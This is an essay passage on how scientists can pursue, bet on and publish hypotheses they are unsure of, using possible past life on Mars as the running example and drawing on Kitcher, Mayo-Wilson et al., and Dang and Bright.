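An astrobiologist who believes in past life on Mars can act on that belief in many ways before anyone else accepts it. She can bet on it, for instance, since she will bear the loss herself. But somebody has to decide when the bet pays, so in practice she will be betting on what scientists establish. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Mars had life but only a 15 percent chance that laboratories will confirm it by 2045, she should pay up to 15 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they do. The low price would be little evidence about whether Mars had life.

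She can also campaign for a mission to collect the Cheyava Falls core. Suppose the mission is worth its cost if the core has more than a 10 percent chance of containing traces of life. An official who puts that chance at 20 percent and one who puts it at 60 should both support the mission, so she doesn't need to persuade either of them to share her view. She would also be unwise to exaggerate, because an official who heard that scientists had already found life might reasonably ask why the government should pay billions of dollars to find out.

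Most of all, she can use her belief to choose what to work on. Philosophers call this pursuing a hypothesis, and it needs much less support than accepting one. Suppose she could spend a year testing whether microbes leave leopard spots in Jezero-like mud, and a success would be worth 20 times the resources spent. The experiments are worth doing if their chance of success is above 5 percent, whereas announcing Martian life might require 99 percent confidence. If the idea is false, she will probably lose a year, and her own experiments may reveal the mistake. A false idea is harder to correct once her field has accepted it, because people stop doing the experiments that would have exposed it.

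However, a low threshold doesn't make every improbable hypothesis worth pursuing. Even a quite probable hypothesis can be a bad research topic if no affordable experiment could provide evidence about it, as with microbes that lived many kilometers below the Martian surface. Vickers (2020), in *Expecting the unexpected in the search for extraterrestrial life*, compares research funding to an investment portfolio that mixes low, medium and high risks. Unlike investors, he notes, space scientists can sometimes find low-risk projects with high rewards, and while such projects are available there is less reason to fund risky ones.

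### Why a community needs people on the less likely idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) doubts that the difference between belief and pursuit matters much for a scientist considered alone. If she wants true beliefs for herself, she should normally work on the theory that is more likely to be true. The case for working on the less likely theory depends on what her colleagues are doing.

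Kitcher imagines chemists with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees that one is more promising, so everyone uses it, and if it is the wrong one, they never find the answer. In one of his models, n people working on a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is how promising the method is and k is how quickly the probability rises as more people work on it. Each additional person raises the probability less than the one before.

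The same formula can describe ten laboratories trying to find out how the leopard spots formed. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a nonbiological reaction caused them, a 30 percent chance that microbes did, and a 10 percent chance that the cause is something nobody is studying. Let k be 0.3.

| Laboratories on the lifeless explanation | Laboratories on microbes | Chance of finding the answer |
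|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |

If all ten study the lifeless explanation, the tenth adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of success. It would add nearly 8 if it studied the microbial explanation instead. The best division is six on the lifeless explanation and four on the microbial one, even if every scientist thinks the lifeless explanation is twice as likely.

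Scientists don't have to be altruistic for this to work. Kitcher supposes that they want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With these numbers, laboratories would keep switching until eight were working on the non-biological explanation and two on microbes. That is not quite the best division, but it is much better than having all ten work on the non-biological explanation. A scientist may therefore work on Martian microbes because fewer others do, so her choice of topic doesn't show what she believes.

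Kitcher assumes that scientists can recognize a correct answer when they get one, which is too optimistic for Mars. Growing perfect leopard spots with microbes in a laboratory would show that microbes can make them, but not that microbes made the ones in Jezero. Making them without microbes would leave the same uncertainty. Dividing the work would still improve the estimates of both probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

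When nearly everyone abandons an idea, evidence for it can go unnoticed for years, as happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers sensibly trusted such a large study, and few looked for bacteria until Robin Warren saw them under a better stain in 1979.

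In computer simulations of similar situations, groups found the better of two methods more reliably when their members heard about only some of one another's results, or when they began with strong opinions that early results couldn't easily overturn. Either condition kept members from abandoning a good method after a few unlucky results. But when both conditions held, groups often failed to agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that mechanisms that keep scientists working on different ideas can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

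In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove that a research method can fail for a scientist working alone but succeed for a group. In their example, each scientist has a favorite theory, which she works on with probability 1/n at stage n of her research. Otherwise she works on whichever theory has produced the best results so far. Alone, she may never try the best theory, because she tests only her favorite and whichever theory is doing best at the time. In a connected group where every theory is somebody's favorite, someone keeps testing the best one, and news of its success spreads among colleagues.

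They also prove the reverse, that a method which works for a scientist alone can fail in a group. Suppose a scientist tries a theory at random with probability 1/n in round n. Over an endless career she will do this infinitely often, so she eventually tests every theory. If she relies on a colleague to explore and cuts the probability to 1/n², she can expect to make only about 1.6 random trials in her career. If everyone does the same, the group can settle on an inferior theory and stay there. The proofs cover only the infinitely long run, so astrobiologists can't use them to decide how many people should study microbes this decade.

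A community could get this variety from differences in what its members believe, or just from differences in what they work on. *The Mix Matters*, which uses a similar model, suggests that differences in work may be enough. When scientists in the model moved their opinions closer to their colleagues', inquiry suffered only if they pursued whatever they thought most likely to be true. Astrobiologists therefore don't need to adopt extreme beliefs about Mars for the good of the field, as long as some of them will test ideas they consider unlikely.

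### Must authors believe their conclusions?

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that a scientist may publish an unlikely idea without believing it. They imagine Zahra, a scientist who follows the best methods in her field and arrives at a surprising hypothesis. She knows the rest of the literature is against it and doesn't think she has proved it, but she advocates it in a leading journal. Later research shows she was wrong. Dang and Bright think she behaved exactly as a scientist should.

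Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who proposed in 1907 that X-rays and gamma rays were made of paired particles, one positive and one negative. He defended the theory in print for years, although he knew that other experiments counted against it. In a private letter of 1910 he called it the best model available and added that he had "no right to claim more". The theory was false, but the dispute over it encouraged much useful work on X-rays.

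Dang and Bright consider three rules that philosophers have proposed for ordinary assertions, and reject each one for scientific papers:

- Authors can't be required to publish only truths, because scientists with conflicting results all need to report them, and at most one side can be right.
- Nor can they be required to have justification from all the available evidence. That evidence includes the poor record of new findings on hard problems, which may outweigh the data in any single paper.
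- A rule that authors must believe their conclusions would favor people who didn't know about that record, or who arrogantly thought it didn't apply to them.

The earlier example, in which only 10 of 1,000 tested claims were true and about 86 percent of the accepted ones were false, supports the last two points. An author in such a field should give her own positive result about a 14 percent chance of being true. She should still publish it so that other scientists can check it.

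In place of the three rules, Dang and Bright suggest that a conclusion should be one the author would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her latest study, properly done, and the literature her field expects her to consult. This standard is stricter than their title implies. Our astrobiologist believes that Mars had life, but she couldn't yet publish that as a finding, because much of her confidence comes from outside any study and the Cheyava Falls evidence doesn't justify the conclusion by itself. Zahra is in the opposite position, since she publishes a conclusion she doesn't believe.

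Some scientists disliked Dang and Bright's argument. *Philosophers argue that scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed* (2021), a post on the biology blog Sandwalk, criticized it for releasing scientists from standards they had considered essential. The post overlooks how much Dang and Bright still demand of scientists' methods and knowledge of the literature.

Dang and Bright apply their lenient rule only to claims that scientists address to one another, and they want a different standard for advice to the public. A medical ethicist, commenting on the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins, raised the more serious objection that the public soon hears about journal articles too. Cambridge University, for example, promoted the K2-18b team's paper as the "strongest hints yet" of life outside the solar system. National Geographic quoted an astrobiologist who wished that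 the coverage had reflected his colleagues' skepticism. Only 6.6 percent of the astrobiologists surveyed soon afterwards agreed that anyone had probably found life on K2-18b.

Better wording would answer much of this objection. Dang and Bright acknowledge that authors could hedge, for example by saying what their own data indicate or by proposing a claim for further investigation. They set that option aside because they care more about which claims scientists take up than about how scientists phrase them. But phrasing matters to readers who can't judge the work. Bragg wrote of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. He could have written that paired particles explained his results better than the rival theory did, and other physicists would have had just as much reason to test the idea.

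### "I think it likely" and "we have shown"

A paper about a Martian rock might contain any of these four statements, and each tells the reader something different:

| Statement | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| "The pale centers of the spots contain iron and sulfur." | What the team measured |
| "If the mud stayed below 100 °C, we estimate that these spots are three times as probable with microbes as without." | How strong the team thinks the evidence is, and on what assumption |
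| "I think it likely that Mars once had life." | One person's degree of belief, including her prior |
| "We have shown that Mars once had life." | That other scientists can build on the claim |

The third statement would not belong in a journal article under Strevens's rule that scientists should argue in print only from tests. It is proper in an interview, a grant application or a signed commentary, where readers can ask for her reasons. She should say "I", because "we think it likely" suggests that all her coauthors agree, and "it is likely" sounds like a finding. She should also give a number if she can, and say how much of her confidence comes from evidence in the rock.

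"Scientists have probably found life" is a poor compromise between the last two statements, because it could mean either that life probably made the spots or that the evidence is nearly good enough to settle the matter. NASA's administrator, Sean Duffy, was also ambiguous when he called Cheyava Falls the "closest we have ever come" to discovering life on Mars. Vickers and his coauthors point out that if the spots formed without life and nothing alive was ever near them, nobody came close to discovering it. Duffy could have called Cheyava Falls the most promising rock anyone had yet examined on Mars, which would be a defensible opinion whatever made the spots.
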